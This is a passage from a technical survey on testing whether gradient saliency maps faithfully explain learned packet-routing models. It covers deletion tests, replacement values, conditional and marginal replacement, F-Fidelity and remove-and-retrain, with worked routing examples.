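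| Infidelity | E[(δ·φ − (M(x) − M(x − δ)))²] | How accurately do the map's numbers predict changes in the margin? | Low |

Keeping the top k inputs means replacing the bottom n − k. If both tests use the same replacement values, the insertion curve is the deletion curve for the reversed order, read backwards, and step 7 has already produced it. Petsiuk and colleagues used different replacements for the two tests, so their tests were separate. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favors deletion for judging image maps because its early steps stay close to the real image, while insertion starts from a blank one.

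The usual summary of a curve is the area under it. This works well for a class probability, which cannot go below 0. A score margin has no such floor, and neither does a Q-value. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, adapted the area to models that output a quantity, by comparing the curve with a straight line between its endpoints. For deletion, the signed area between the line and the curve is

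(n + 1)/2 · (D_0 + D_n) − (D_0 + D_1 + … + D_n),

and a larger value is better. If B takes A's stretch first and then A's distance, the margins are 0.0023, −0.0011 and 0, and the area is +0.0023. The opposite order gives −0.0023, and the average of the two is zero. Hama and colleagues show that random orders always average zero when each input has its own separate effect on the output. Interactions between inputs move this average away from zero, so one has to run the random orders to know what a useless map would score.

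One test of the measure used a neural network that predicts house prices in Bangalore from 38 inputs, and exchanged values between pairs of real houses. Kernel SHAP, a slower method that estimates an input's average effect across many combinations of the others, ranked the inputs best overall, and integrated gradients did nearly as well. Most of the inputs were yes-or-no facts about a house, which are hard for a method that needs values in between. The result is therefore encouraging for gradient maps of tabular inputs, although it covers only one method on one model of that kind.

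Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. The original versions use the probability of the predicted class instead of a margin. Both depend on k, so *ERASER* averages them over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words. With 33 inputs, the nearest practical choice is the top 1, 2, 3, 7 and 17 inputs.

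Their results show why the comparison with random rankings matters. On film reviews, gradient maps had an average comprehensiveness of 0.142, against 0.058 for random rankings. On a task of checking claims against written sources, the gap was smaller, at 0.059 against 0.034. The gradient maps' sufficiency on that second task was 0.136, against 0.122 for random rankings. Lower sufficiency is better, so the words that the gradient ranked highest were slightly less useful to the classifier on their own than words picked at random.

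Infidelity is the only measure in the table that depends on the map's actual numbers as well as their order. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines it for any distribution of changes that a tester considers meaningful. In the formula, δ lists how far each input falls and φ is the map. The predicted drop in the margin is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The tester subtracts the actual drop, squares the difference and averages over many draws of δ. For maps such as integrated gradients, whose entries already include the size of the change, the predicted drop is the sum of the entries for the replaced inputs.

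Doubling every number in a map leaves its deletion curve unchanged but can greatly increase its infidelity. A map of absolute values, like the early one by Simonyan and colleagues, will usually score badly on infidelity too, because it discards the signs.

The result also depends on how much the test changes the inputs. Yeh and colleagues prove that when single inputs change by tiny amounts, the map with the lowest infidelity is the plain gradient. Any correctly computed margin gradient would therefore pass a test with tiny changes, but the test wouldn't measure the effects of larger ones. For example, it would miss the effect of v's distance, which changes the next hop only when v moves far enough. If an operator wants to know about queues filling up, the test should change queues by realistic amounts.

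These measures address different questions, so they can disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

### Flip rates and margins

The most natural outcome to measure for a router is whether the next hop changes. The flip rate is the share of tested decisions in which it does. It needs no choice of scale, and an operator can understand it immediately.

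The weakness of the flip rate is that it depends heavily on how close the decisions were to begin with. Giving B the stretch of A lowers B's margin by 0.0035. The same drop would flip a decision with a margin of 0.001 or 0.003, but not one with a margin of 0.01 or 0.05. The flip rate across those four decisions would be 50%, even though the input had the same effect on each. Even unimportant inputs will therefore have high flip rates in a network where most margins are tiny, while an input can matter a great deal without ever flipping a choice on its own if most margins are large.

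In Manfredi and colleagues' model, two neighbours with equal hop distances, queues and degrees have identical inputs, so their scores tie exactly. This can easily happen on a lightly loaded grid. The next hop then depends on how the program breaks ties, which no map of the model's inputs can explain. Almost any change to either neighbour's inputs will break the tie, so it makes sense to report these decisions separately.

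One can group the remaining decisions by their original margin and compare the map's order with random orders inside each group. The average change in the margin should appear next to the flip rate. If replacing the top-ranked input flips 40% of close decisions and replacing a random input flips 38%, the map's ranking is only slightly better than a random one.

### Playing out the altered choice

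A flip shows that the model would have chosen a different next hop, but not whether the packet would have done better or worse. To find out, one can save the simulator's state at the moment of the decision, send the packet to the altered next hop, and let the unmodified model make every later choice under the same traffic. The result can be judged by the same measures Manfredi and colleagues use for their routing, which are the share of packets delivered, the delay, and the number of times nodes forward each packet.

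Path length often stays the same after a flip, because networks tend to have several equally short routes. Suppose a packet must travel three columns across and three rows up a grid where nodes can reach only the nodes directly beside, above or below them. There are 20 routes of six hops, half beginning with a step across and half with a step up. Either first step leaves five hops to go, so switching between them doesn't change the path length. The delay may still change if the queues along the new route are longer or shorter.

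Coarse measures can also hide small effects. Chen and colleagues apply a margin of 0.05 when they score predictions of shortest paths, so a flip that lengthens a route only slightly might not affect their accuracy figure. In the two-neighbour example, the shortest possible route is 3.88 radio ranges through A and 4.04 through B, but the actual lengths depend on the positions of later nodes, which the model doesn't receive as inputs.

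If replacing a queue length flips the choice between two equally short routes, the model used the queue length, and a faithful map should show that. An unchanged path length is therefore not evidence against a map. The margin and the flip rate are the relevant outcomes for testing the map, while delivery and delay measure how much the choice affected the packet.

A deletion test can also replace an input in every decision throughout a simulation and measure the network's overall performance. This shows how much the network as a whole relies on the input, but it is a poor test of individual maps. The altered choices change the queues, which are inputs to later decisions, so the model soon faces states that differ from the ones the maps describe.

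### Inputs that duplicate each other

When a test replaces a single input, other inputs can still carry the same information. Yeh and colleagues point out that removing scattered pixels from an image loses very little information because the surrounding pixels remain, so they suggest removing whole squares.

Routing inputs overlap in a similar way. If hop distances are accurate, the smallest distance among a node's neighbours is always one less than the node's own distance. Manfredi and colleagues' model receives both numbers, so it effectively gets the same fact twice. A network could learn to use either number or both, and replacing only one also produces an impossible input.

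Suppose a model's margin stays at 2 as long as either of two duplicate inputs keeps its original value, but falls to 0 when both are replaced. A tester who replaced only one input at a time would wrongly conclude that the model ignores this information. The deletion curve is 2, 2, 0 in either order, and the area formula gives −1, so zero is not always the right score for a useless map. Hama and colleagues describe the general rule that an interaction among several inputs has no effect on the curve until the last of them changes.

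The remedy is to replace related inputs as a group, and the simplest way to do this is to make a physical change and recalculate every input that depends on it. Suppose A's queue holds 30 packets and the queues at v's other three neighbours hold 4, 6 and 8. The model receives the minimum of 4, the mean of 12 and the maximum of 30 as shared inputs. Cutting A's queue to 6 packets reduces the mean to 6 and the maximum to 8. It may also reduce the number of packets at A for the same destination, since that number cannot exceed the length of the queue. B's score can change too, because the mean and maximum are shared inputs.

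One way to rank groups is to multiply each member's margin gradient by its planned change and add the signed results. Adding absolute values would count duplicated information more than once and hide effects that cancel. Larger groups tend to move the margin more, so a fair comparison uses random groups of the same size.

A group test does not show which member of the group the model relies on, so it helps to also replace each member alone. If single replacements have no effect but replacing the group does, the members probably stand in for one another. If replacing one member has nearly the same effect as replacing the group, the model probably depends on that member. If neither test changes the margin, the model did not need that information for this choice, at least for changes of the size tested.

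### Sampling decisions from a simulation

Simulators produce many decisions, but those decisions are far from independent. In Manfredi and colleagues' simulator, the packet at the front of each node's queue makes one choice per time step. A 1,000-step run, the length of one of their training rounds, could therefore record up to 64,000 decisions on a 64-node grid. But consecutive choices by one packet share a destination and have nearly the same distances, and packets passing through the same congested area encounter the same queues.

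Treating such decisions as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. A standard approximation from survey statistics gives the effective sample size. If each run contributes m decisions, and the outcomes of two decisions from the same run have a correlation of ρ, then N decisions are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 decisions from 10 runs are worth about 33 independent decisions, while 1,000 from 50 runs are worth about 149. Many short samples from separate runs, with different traffic and layouts, are therefore better than one long recording. For the same reason, a confidence interval should come from resampling whole runs rather than single decisions.

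The mix of sampled decisions also matters. A random sample contains more decisions from packets that take many hops, because each hop requires a decision. It may also contain few cases in which no neighbour is closer to the destination than the current node. In Chen and colleagues' formula, those are roughly the cases where the second line applies and stretch stops mattering, so a map could fail on them without changing the average much. Sampling a fixed number of decisions from each type of situation avoids this. Different maps should also be tested on the same decisions with the same replacement values, so that any difference in their results comes from the maps.

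### Top-ranked against bottom-ranked inputs

A simpler test changes just two inputs, the ones a map ranks highest and lowest, by equal amounts. Changing the top-ranked input should move the prediction more. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) used this as one of five checks on explanations. Metamorphic testing is a way to test programs whose correct output nobody knows. The tester specifies how the output should respond when the input changes, then looks for violations.

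Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models to predict house prices from 8 facts about Californian districts, and another 85 to predict the quality of red wine from 11 chemical measurements. They kept every model whose squared error was within 15% of the best for its dataset, which left 16 models for housing and 27 for wine. They then checked the explanation methods SHAP and LIME on 50 test inputs per dataset. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs near the input.

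| Result | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-ranked input moved the prediction at least as much as the top-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Rank correlation between importance and actual effect, over all inputs | 0.626 | 0.711 | 0.290 | 0.313 |
| Effects of the top two inputs not in proportion to their importance | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

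Random importance scores gave a rank correlation of about zero, so both methods did much better than chance. They were much better at identifying the most and least important inputs than at ordering those in between. On the wine dataset, LIME ordered the top and bottom inputs correctly 80% of the time, but its full ranking was only weakly related to the actual effects. The sizes of the importance scores were even less reliable. Depending on the dataset and method, 26% to 33% of the inputs that the explanations marked as irrelevant shifted the prediction or the explanation by more than a set tolerance.

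These figures cannot serve as estimates for gradient maps of routing models, because Spieker and colleagues tested no gradient maps and kept only ensembles of decision trees. Their original 85 models included neural networks, but none was accurate enough to keep. They caution that the results depend on the size of the change, which they chose from preliminary trials. They also treat a violation as a reason to investigate rather than proof that an explanation is wrong.

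The top-against-bottom comparison would be even easier to pass in routing. Of the 33 inputs at a node with four neighbours, eight belong to neighbours that are neither the winner nor the runner-up. Small changes to those eight cannot affect the margin between the top two, so a map passes if it ranks any influential input first and one of the eight last. The rank correlation is a stricter test, especially when calculated without those eight inputs.

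## What should replace a deleted input?

The result of a deletion test depends on the replacement value as well as on the map. Many papers call this value a baseline, the same term used for the starting point of integrated gradients. A poor choice can create a combination of values that no real network state could produce, and the test then measures how the model reacts to an impossible input.

### Constraints on routing inputs

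Routing inputs constrain one another because nodes compute many of them from the same few measurements. In the wireless model of Manfredi and colleagues, for example:

- The minimum of a quantity over a node's neighbours cannot exceed the mean, and the mean cannot exceed the maximum. Each neighbour's own value lies between the minimum and the maximum.
- A node's queue for one destination cannot be longer than its whole queue.
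- If hop counts are accurate, a neighbour's distance to the destination differs from the current node's by at most one.
- If a node has four neighbours, their mean queue length is a multiple of a quarter of a packet.

The smaller model of Chen and colleagues scores neighbours by distance and stretch. Stretch cannot be below 1, because a detour through a third point is never shorter than the straight line. A neighbour's distance to the destination also cannot differ from the current node's by more than one radio range.

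Replacing one input and leaving the rest alone often breaks such a constraint. In the earlier example, four neighbours have queues of 30, 4, 6 and 8 packets. If a tester replaces the maximum with 10, it is then less than both the mean of 12 and the queue of 30.

Training fits the model's outputs only for inputs that occur in training, so its outputs for impossible inputs are largely accidental. Sarpong and Commey call such outputs extrapolation. They cite evidence that a model's breakdown on unfamiliar inputs can fully explain why a saliency map does well in a deletion test.

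Zero is a common replacement but a poor one for the wireless model. Under that model's scaling, (f + 1)/(f_max + 1), a zero would mean a queue of minus one packets or a destination minus one hops away. If a queue can hold 99 packets, an empty queue has a scaled value of 0.01, so the network will probably respond to zero much as it responds to an empty queue. Replacing a neighbour's queue value with zero may therefore make the network more likely to choose that neighbour.

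### When removing a penalty lowers the score

The two-neighbour example, in which the packet goes to B, shows how badly a zero can mislead. Stretch is a penalty in the formula, so removing B's stretch should raise B's score from −0.1481 to

−0.03606 − 0.03084 − 0.06 = −0.1269.

But stretch also helps decide which line of the formula applies. A neighbour is on the first line if its distance to the destination is below 1.02 d(v, D) + 0.57 ns − 0.69. With B's real stretch of 1.060 this limit is 3.592, but with a stretch of zero it is only 2.988. B's distance is 3.084, so B moves to the second line and its score becomes

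0.03 × 3.606 − 0.04 × 3.084 − 0.15 = −0.1652.

Margin gradient times input predicts that zeroing B's stretch will increase B's lead by 0.0212. Instead, the lead shrinks by 0.0171 and the packet goes to A. The test would count this against the map, although the entry is exactly right as long as B stays on the first line.

Zeroing the stretch of both neighbours causes a different error. A's distance of 2.970 is just below the new limit, so A stays on the first line with a score of −0.1258 and beats B by 0.039. If B had stayed there too, A would have won by only 0.0011. The next hop is A either way, so the flip rate would not reveal the problem. But the measured effect on the margin is 0.0418 instead of 0.0035, which makes stretch look twelve times as influential as it is.

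A small change to the formula shows that these results have nothing to do with routing. If the first line also applied whenever stretch was below 1, the new formula would always choose the same next hop as the old one, because no real neighbour has such a stretch. But zeroing B's stretch would leave B ahead by 0.0235 under the new formula, instead of behind by 0.0148. The same map would therefore pass the test on one router and fail it on the other, even though both behave identically in use.

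People can exploit this freedom. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes an attack on Shapley values, which measure an input's importance by averaging its contribution over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. The attackers built models that relied entirely on a sensitive attribute, such as race, for realistic inputs, then changed the models' behaviour on unrealistic inputs until the attribute's Shapley values indicated no importance.

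The formula only approximates the trained network, which may respond differently to a stretch of zero. Training included no such value, so there is no particular reason to trust the network's response either.

### Constants, shuffled values and other neighbours

A more sensible test would replace B's stretch with values it could have had. At B's distance from the destination, a node within range of v must lie on a short arc, where stretch runs from 1.054 to 1.277. The packet goes to A whenever B's stretch exceeds 1.176. The table shows what happens when a tester changes only B's stretch.

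| Replacement for B's stretch | Value | B's margin over A | Next hop | Possible for this packet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.060 | +0.0023 | B | Yes |
| Zero | 0 | −0.0148 | A | No |
| Smallest stretch any node can have | 1 | +0.0035 | B | No |
| Average of A's and B's | 1.146 | +0.0006 | B | Yes |
| Value from an unrelated packet | 2.5 | −0.0265 | A | No |
| Random positions on the arc | 1.054 to 1.277 | +0.0004 on average | A in 40% of cases | Yes |
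| A's value | 1.233 | −0.0011 | A | Yes |

A stretch of 1 is possible in general but not here, because B would have to lie on the straight line from origin to destination, two radio ranges from v. So it is not enough to check each input against its own limits.

Replacing a deleted input with a constant, such as zero or an average, takes almost no computation. This works only if the model treats the constant as missing information, which ordinary training doesn't teach it to do. An average has a typical magnitude, but it can still be impossible in context. If the average distance in the training data is five hops and v is twelve hops from the destination, no neighbour of v can be five hops away.

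The choice of replacement can also determine which kind of map ranks the inputs best. In a linear model, replacing an input with zero changes the output by the input's weight times its value, so gradient times input gives the best ranking. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by half the weight on average, so the plain gradient gives the best ranking. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove both results in *Back to the Baseline*. As the running example showed, the two rankings can differ.

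Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 explanation methods on an image classifier, using over 2,000 images. The methods' ranking in the deletion test depended so much on what replaced the deleted input that a researcher could choose a replacement to favour a particular method. Insertion tests gave steadier rankings, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, so the steadiness was not a sign of reliability.

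To find a replacement that carries no information for the model, they then generated an image that sets all the inputs to the model's last layer to zero. This image removed more information than the usual constants and stayed closer to the training images. The method would be harder to use on a router with a single output, because every candidate replaced this way would get the same fixed score. No score is neutral in the wireless model, where −1 means that delivery is near and −100 means that the network has dropped the packet.

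Shuffling replaces an input with its value from another recorded decision. Every value is real, but the method assumes that the input is independent of the others. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention shuffled datasets with retired children and people who left school before they were born. The stretch of 2.5 in the table is a similar case in routing. It might be normal for a packet going around a large gap in the network, but v's own stretch is 1.202, and no position of the origin could give a neighbour within range a stretch of 2.5.

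Borgonovo and colleagues propose a restricted shuffle. They convert each input to a normal distribution according to its rank in the data, predict it from the other inputs, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert the result back. No value can leave the range found in the data, so stretch would stay above 1. They prove that the new data follow the original distribution if a Gaussian copula describes how the inputs depend on one another, meaning that the inputs are jointly normal after the conversion. Strict routing constraints don't fit that assumption because, unless two inputs are perfectly correlated, a Gaussian copula gives every combination of their ranks some chance of occurring, including combinations where the queue for one destination is longer than the whole queue.

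Replacing a deleted input with the value from another neighbour of the same node takes little computation and keeps the input realistic for that node and packet. This helps explain why the model preferred neighbour B to neighbour A, but it can only test inputs on which the two differ. Related inputs have to be replaced together. If B's total queue length is changed to A's 4 packets while B's count for one destination stays at 7, the inputs describe an impossible queue.

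In the wireless model, copying A's queue to B would also make the shared mean wrong. Swapping the two neighbours' queues, along with their queues for the destination, avoids this because it leaves the minimum, mean and maximum over the neighbours unchanged. A swap changes both scores, so it has a larger effect than a copy. In the running example, swapping the two stretches puts A ahead by 0.0046, about four times as much as the copy did.

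### Conditional and marginal replacement

Researchers disagree more deeply about whether a replacement should depend on the remaining inputs. Marginal replacement draws a missing input from its overall distribution regardless of the others, as shuffling does. Conditional replacement draws it from the values it could take alongside the others, as the random positions on the arc do. Most of this debate is about Shapley values, but the same choice affects deletion tests.

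Suppose a model uses the length of A's whole queue and ignores the length of A's queue for the packet's destination. The two lengths have a correlation of 0.9, and both are one standard deviation above average. Suppose also that all the relationships are linear and that A's whole queue adds 1 more to B's margin than an average queue would. A correct map ranks the whole queue first and the ignored input second.

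| Replacement | Margin due to the queue, correct order | Margin due to the queue, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Conditional | 1, 0.9, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

Under marginal replacement, deleting the whole-queue input removes the entire effect. Under conditional replacement, the tester fills in the deleted value using the queue for the destination, which is still present and implies that the whole queue is long. Most of the effect remains until the tester also deletes that second input, which the model never uses. On the area measure of Hama and colleagues from the previous section, the correct and reversed maps differ by 1.0 under marginal replacement (+0.5 against −0.5) but by only 0.1 under conditional replacement (−0.4 against −0.5). Shapley values average over the two deletion orders, so conditional Shapley values would give the ignored input 45% of the credit.

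Chen, Janizek and colleagues found the same effect in real data (*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, 2020). They trained a linear model on health records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input to the model, but conditional Shapley values gave it some of the credit because it correlates with inputs the model did use.

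The paper argues that the right choice depends on the purpose, and supports each choice with an experiment. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default, and the test replaced each applicant's top-ranked inputs with average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when the inputs were chosen by marginal rankings than by conditional ones. In the second, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response. Conditional rankings found more of the 40 because they spread credit to related genes that the model had left out.

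The loan result was certain in advance because the model was linear on the scale that the paper used, and for a linear model the marginal Shapley value of an input is exactly the change caused by setting that input to its average. The experiment still illustrates why marginal replacement suits questions about a model. Neither a loan applicant nor a network operator gains anything by changing an input that the model ignores. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) also recommends marginal values for debugging, since they can show which of two correlated inputs a model uses.

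Faithfulness concerns what the model itself computes, which favours marginal replacement. But the stricter definition from Madsen and colleagues also requires altered inputs to resemble the training data, and marginal replacement often produces inputs that don't. People reading the results don't seem to notice this. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating, which is evidence only of plausibility, to a method that draws every missing input independently and so makes impossible combinations more common.

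Conditional replacement is also harder to carry out because it requires estimating how the inputs depend on one another. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that the explanation inherits any errors in that estimate. The estimate takes "at least one more model", in the words of the full title of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019). A simple option, used in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), is to find the real examples that best match the remaining inputs and copy their values for the missing ones.

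In routing, conditional replacement can restore exactly what the tester meant to remove. In the earlier example, the four queues hold 30, 4, 6 and 8 packets. If the tester deletes the first, its value can still be calculated from the other three and the mean of all four, 12, as 4 × 12 − 18 = 30. Conditional replacement therefore puts the 30 back, the output stays the same, and the queue appears not to matter. Picard and colleagues describe a similar failure in a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the snow is deleted, the software that fills in the picture replaces it with more snow. The remedy for routing is again to replace related inputs as a group.

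Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise that draws values as marginal replacement does but keeps only those that produce inputs a classifier labels realistic. For a router, explicit constraint checks could do part of the classifier's job, for example by discarding any stretch for B outside the range 1.054 to 1.277. The compromise reduces the credit that unused inputs receive but may not eliminate it, because the remaining inputs still affect which values are kept. It also cannot solve the problem of the four queues, since 30 is the only value that would pass.

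### Editing the network in a simulator

Inputs are easier to replace in routing than in photographs, because they usually come from a simulator that the tester can control. If the tester simulates a physical change, as in the group tests described earlier, the constraints on the inputs hold automatically and nobody has to estimate the inputs' joint distribution.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) studied agents that play Atari games. They moved objects such as bricks, rather than altering pixels, in an editable version of the game that then redrew the screen. They argue that changing pixels directly is inconsistent with the process that produces the picture, so the agent's response may not be well defined.

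They also warn of "fat-hand" interventions, which accidentally change something else that matters. In routing, for example, cutting a link beyond A may lengthen A's route to the destination, but it also reduces A's number of neighbours. If the packet then goes elsewhere, the tester knows the cut link changed the choice but not which input was responsible. The running example allows a cleaner edit, because moving B along its arc to (2.24, 2.12) gives it the same stretch as A without changing its distance.

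Simulator edits are the best default for a router if a realistic simulator is available. They take more work than replacing numbers in a table, and they can still produce states that are possible but very rare, such as a queue of 90 packets in light traffic. A check that Picard and colleagues used on images would help find these states. It uses the activity of the network's inner layers to measure how far an altered input is from the nearest training example. Results from altered inputs that are much farther away than ordinary unseen inputs should be given less weight.

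### Fine-tuning on masked inputs

Another approach is to train the model on examples with missing inputs. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) does this with a copy of the model, in four steps.

1. Copy the trained model and continue training the copy on examples with randomly chosen inputs removed, up to a fraction β of all inputs.
2. Compute the explanation from the original model and take its s highest-ranked inputs.
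3. Remove a random selection of those s inputs, never exceeding the limit from step 1.
4. Measure how much the copy's accuracy falls, and average over many random selections.

Repeating steps 3 and 4 with the inputs outside the top s, whose removal should do little harm, gives a second score. Because the random choice in step 1 does not depend on any explanation, the copy does not learn to recognise the pattern of one particular map. The limit ensures that the test never removes more than the copy has learned to handle.

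To judge a test of explanations, we need explanations of known quality. Zheng and colleagues took a reasonable map and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of it with noise, assuming that more noise makes a map worse. A good test should rank the six versions from least to most noisy. The table gives the rank correlations for tests that remove top-ranked inputs from images, where −1 is perfect and a positive number means the test tended to rank noisier maps higher. ROAR trains a new model on the altered images, and R-Fidelity removes a random part of the top-ranked inputs without further training.

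| Images and map | Ordinary removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, and Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer to mark important regions. For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ordinary removal ranked the maps in nearly reverse order, while F-Fidelity ranked them best, though imperfectly. In the other three rows, R-Fidelity scored as well as F-Fidelity, so removing fewer inputs at random accounts for much of the improvement. Fine-tuning made a visible difference only in the hardest case.

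Fine-tuning also helped with sensor readings from boilers. When the tests removed the lowest-ranked inputs, F-Fidelity scored 0.86, R-Fidelity 0.53 and ordinary removal 0.22, where +1 is perfect. For text classifiers, ordinary removal was already almost perfect. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest first removing random inputs and checking the model's accuracy. If accuracy stays about the same, ordinary removal is enough. For a router, the equivalent check is how often random replacements change the next hop.

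F-Fidelity would need some adaptation for routing. A limit of 10% would allow only two of the wireless model's 21 inputs to be removed in each run, but a change to A's queue can affect eight of the inputs in A's run: its two queue lengths and the six summaries of those quantities over v's neighbours. The limit would have to be high enough for such a group to be removed together. The scaling of Manfredi and colleagues becomes useful here, though, because it leaves no real input at zero, so a fine-tuned copy could learn that zero always means "missing".

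The main objection to fine-tuning is that the deletion test then measures a fine-tuned copy, while the map describes the original model. Suppose the original relies on v's own distance to the destination and ignores the smallest distance among v's neighbours, which is always one hop less. During fine-tuning, the copy can learn to use the neighbours' distance whenever v's own is missing. Deleting v's distance would then barely affect the copy, and the test would wrongly count against a map that ranked v's distance first.

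Training a network on incomplete inputs has the same problem as conditional replacement, because the network learns to infer what it can about the missing inputs from the rest. Taufiq and colleagues mention training a second model on masked inputs as a way to estimate conditional averages.

It is essential to compare the copy with the original on unaltered decisions, checking both the next hops they choose and their score margins. Fitting the copy to the original's scores, rather than to rewards from the network, should keep the two closer. But agreement on complete inputs doesn't prove that the two models use those inputs in the same way. For example, Jacobs and colleagues extracted a decision tree from a VPN classifier. The tree matched the classifier on every test case but missed most of what the classifier could use.

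Newer work avoids the separate copy by including missing inputs in the original training. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B, a language model, to reconstruct text in which a special symbol replaces anywhere from none to all of the words. The model therefore learns to treat the symbol as "no information at this position", and people can test the same model they use. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

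A routing model could learn from incomplete inputs in the same way, which might also help it handle lost updates from its neighbours. It would still learn to infer missing inputs from related ones, so testers would have to delete related inputs together. Testers must also choose this method before training begins, so they cannot use it to test a map of a router that is already in service.

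## Does retraining without an input show what the original model used?

Retrained ablation means training a new model without some of the inputs and comparing its accuracy with the original's. This avoids having to choose replacement values, which may differ from anything the original model saw in training. But it tests whether a model can do the task without an input, and the original may have relied on that input even if the new model does just as well without it.

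### Remove and retrain

The best-known test of this type is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018). It separates the effect of losing information from the effect of giving an image classifier strange-looking images.

1. Train a classifier and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
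2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with an average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five classifiers each time.

The better the map, the faster accuracy should fall as pixels are deleted. For comparison, two baselines choose the pixels at random or with an edge detector, neither of which depends on the model.

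Deleting 90% of the pixels at random from ImageNet photographs cut the original classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but classifiers newly trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original classifier's drop therefore came from the images being unlike those it was trained on. Plain gradients and integrated gradients seemed to work well when tested without retraining, but with retraining they did no better than random rankings, and usually worse, on all three datasets. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of an image, did far better than random.

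In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) obtained a similar result for graph neural networks, which take a set of nodes and the links between them as input. They deleted the top-ranked links and fine-tuned the model on what was left. On most of their six datasets, the links picked by integrated gradients and Grad-CAM were less informative than links picked at random. Graphs are closer to routing data than photographs are, but these models classified whole graphs, such as molecules, and did not choose next hops.

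### Clues in the pattern of deletions

These results count against gradient maps only if retraining measures faithfulness, and later work gives several reasons to doubt that it does. One is that ROAR deletes different pixels from each image, so the retrained model can infer the image's class from the pattern of deletions. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a classifier on these patterns alone, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for a classifier given the full images.

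They separate the sources of information with an identity:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

Here x′ is the altered image, C is the correct class, M is the pattern of deletions, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The left side limits how accurate a new classifier can be. A tester wants to measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixel values. The second term is the information in the pattern. The third term can cancel the second, but it is zero when the altered image shows exactly which pixels were deleted, as it nearly does when the deleted pixels all have the same colour.

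The same thing could happen in routing. Suppose a neighbour's queue always holds either 2 packets or 30, and a correct map ranks the queue length first only when it is 30. ROAR would delete the queue length only in those cases. The new model could learn that a missing queue length means 30 packets, so it would lose no accuracy, and the map would look worthless.

Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes deletions hard to spot by filling each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. When deleted pixels were filled with a fixed colour instead, deleting the most important pixels first and deleting the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight explanation methods, with a rank correlation of −0.01. ROAD's filling raised the correlation to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with a correlation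 of 0.84 when the most important pixels were deleted first. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to test one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

Skipping retraining also means the test runs the original model, the one the map describes. But routing inputs have no surrounding pixels to average, and estimating a deleted value from related inputs can restore it exactly, as in the earlier example of four queues and their mean.

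Ablations of routing models usually remove the same input from every decision, which gives the new model no such clue but also means they don't test a separate map for each decision. ROAR has a milder form of this limitation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) points out that ROAR measures how informative a method's chosen inputs are on average and does not assess the explanation of any particular case.

### Better scores for less informative maps

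Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring saliency maps improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78 of 81. Blurring uses neither the model nor the image, so it cannot add information about the model to the map. The scores probably improve because pixels chosen from a blurred map form solid patches, and deleting these removes more of an object than deleting scattered pixels does. On photographs of birds, retrained accuracy was 28% after deleting a random rectangle covering half the image, compared with 71% after deleting the same number of random pixels.

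Routing inputs have no spatial layout to blur, but a smaller example from the same paper applies to any kind of input. The inputs are two independent random bits, and the correct answer is always the first bit. One map ranks the first bit as more important to the model half the time and the second bit the other half, so deleting the top-ranked bit removes the answer only half the time. Another map always ranks the first bit highest. It gives no information about the model, but it gets a better ROAR score because deleting that bit always removes the answer. Maps therefore score higher for finding inputs that are useful for the task, whatever the model does with them.

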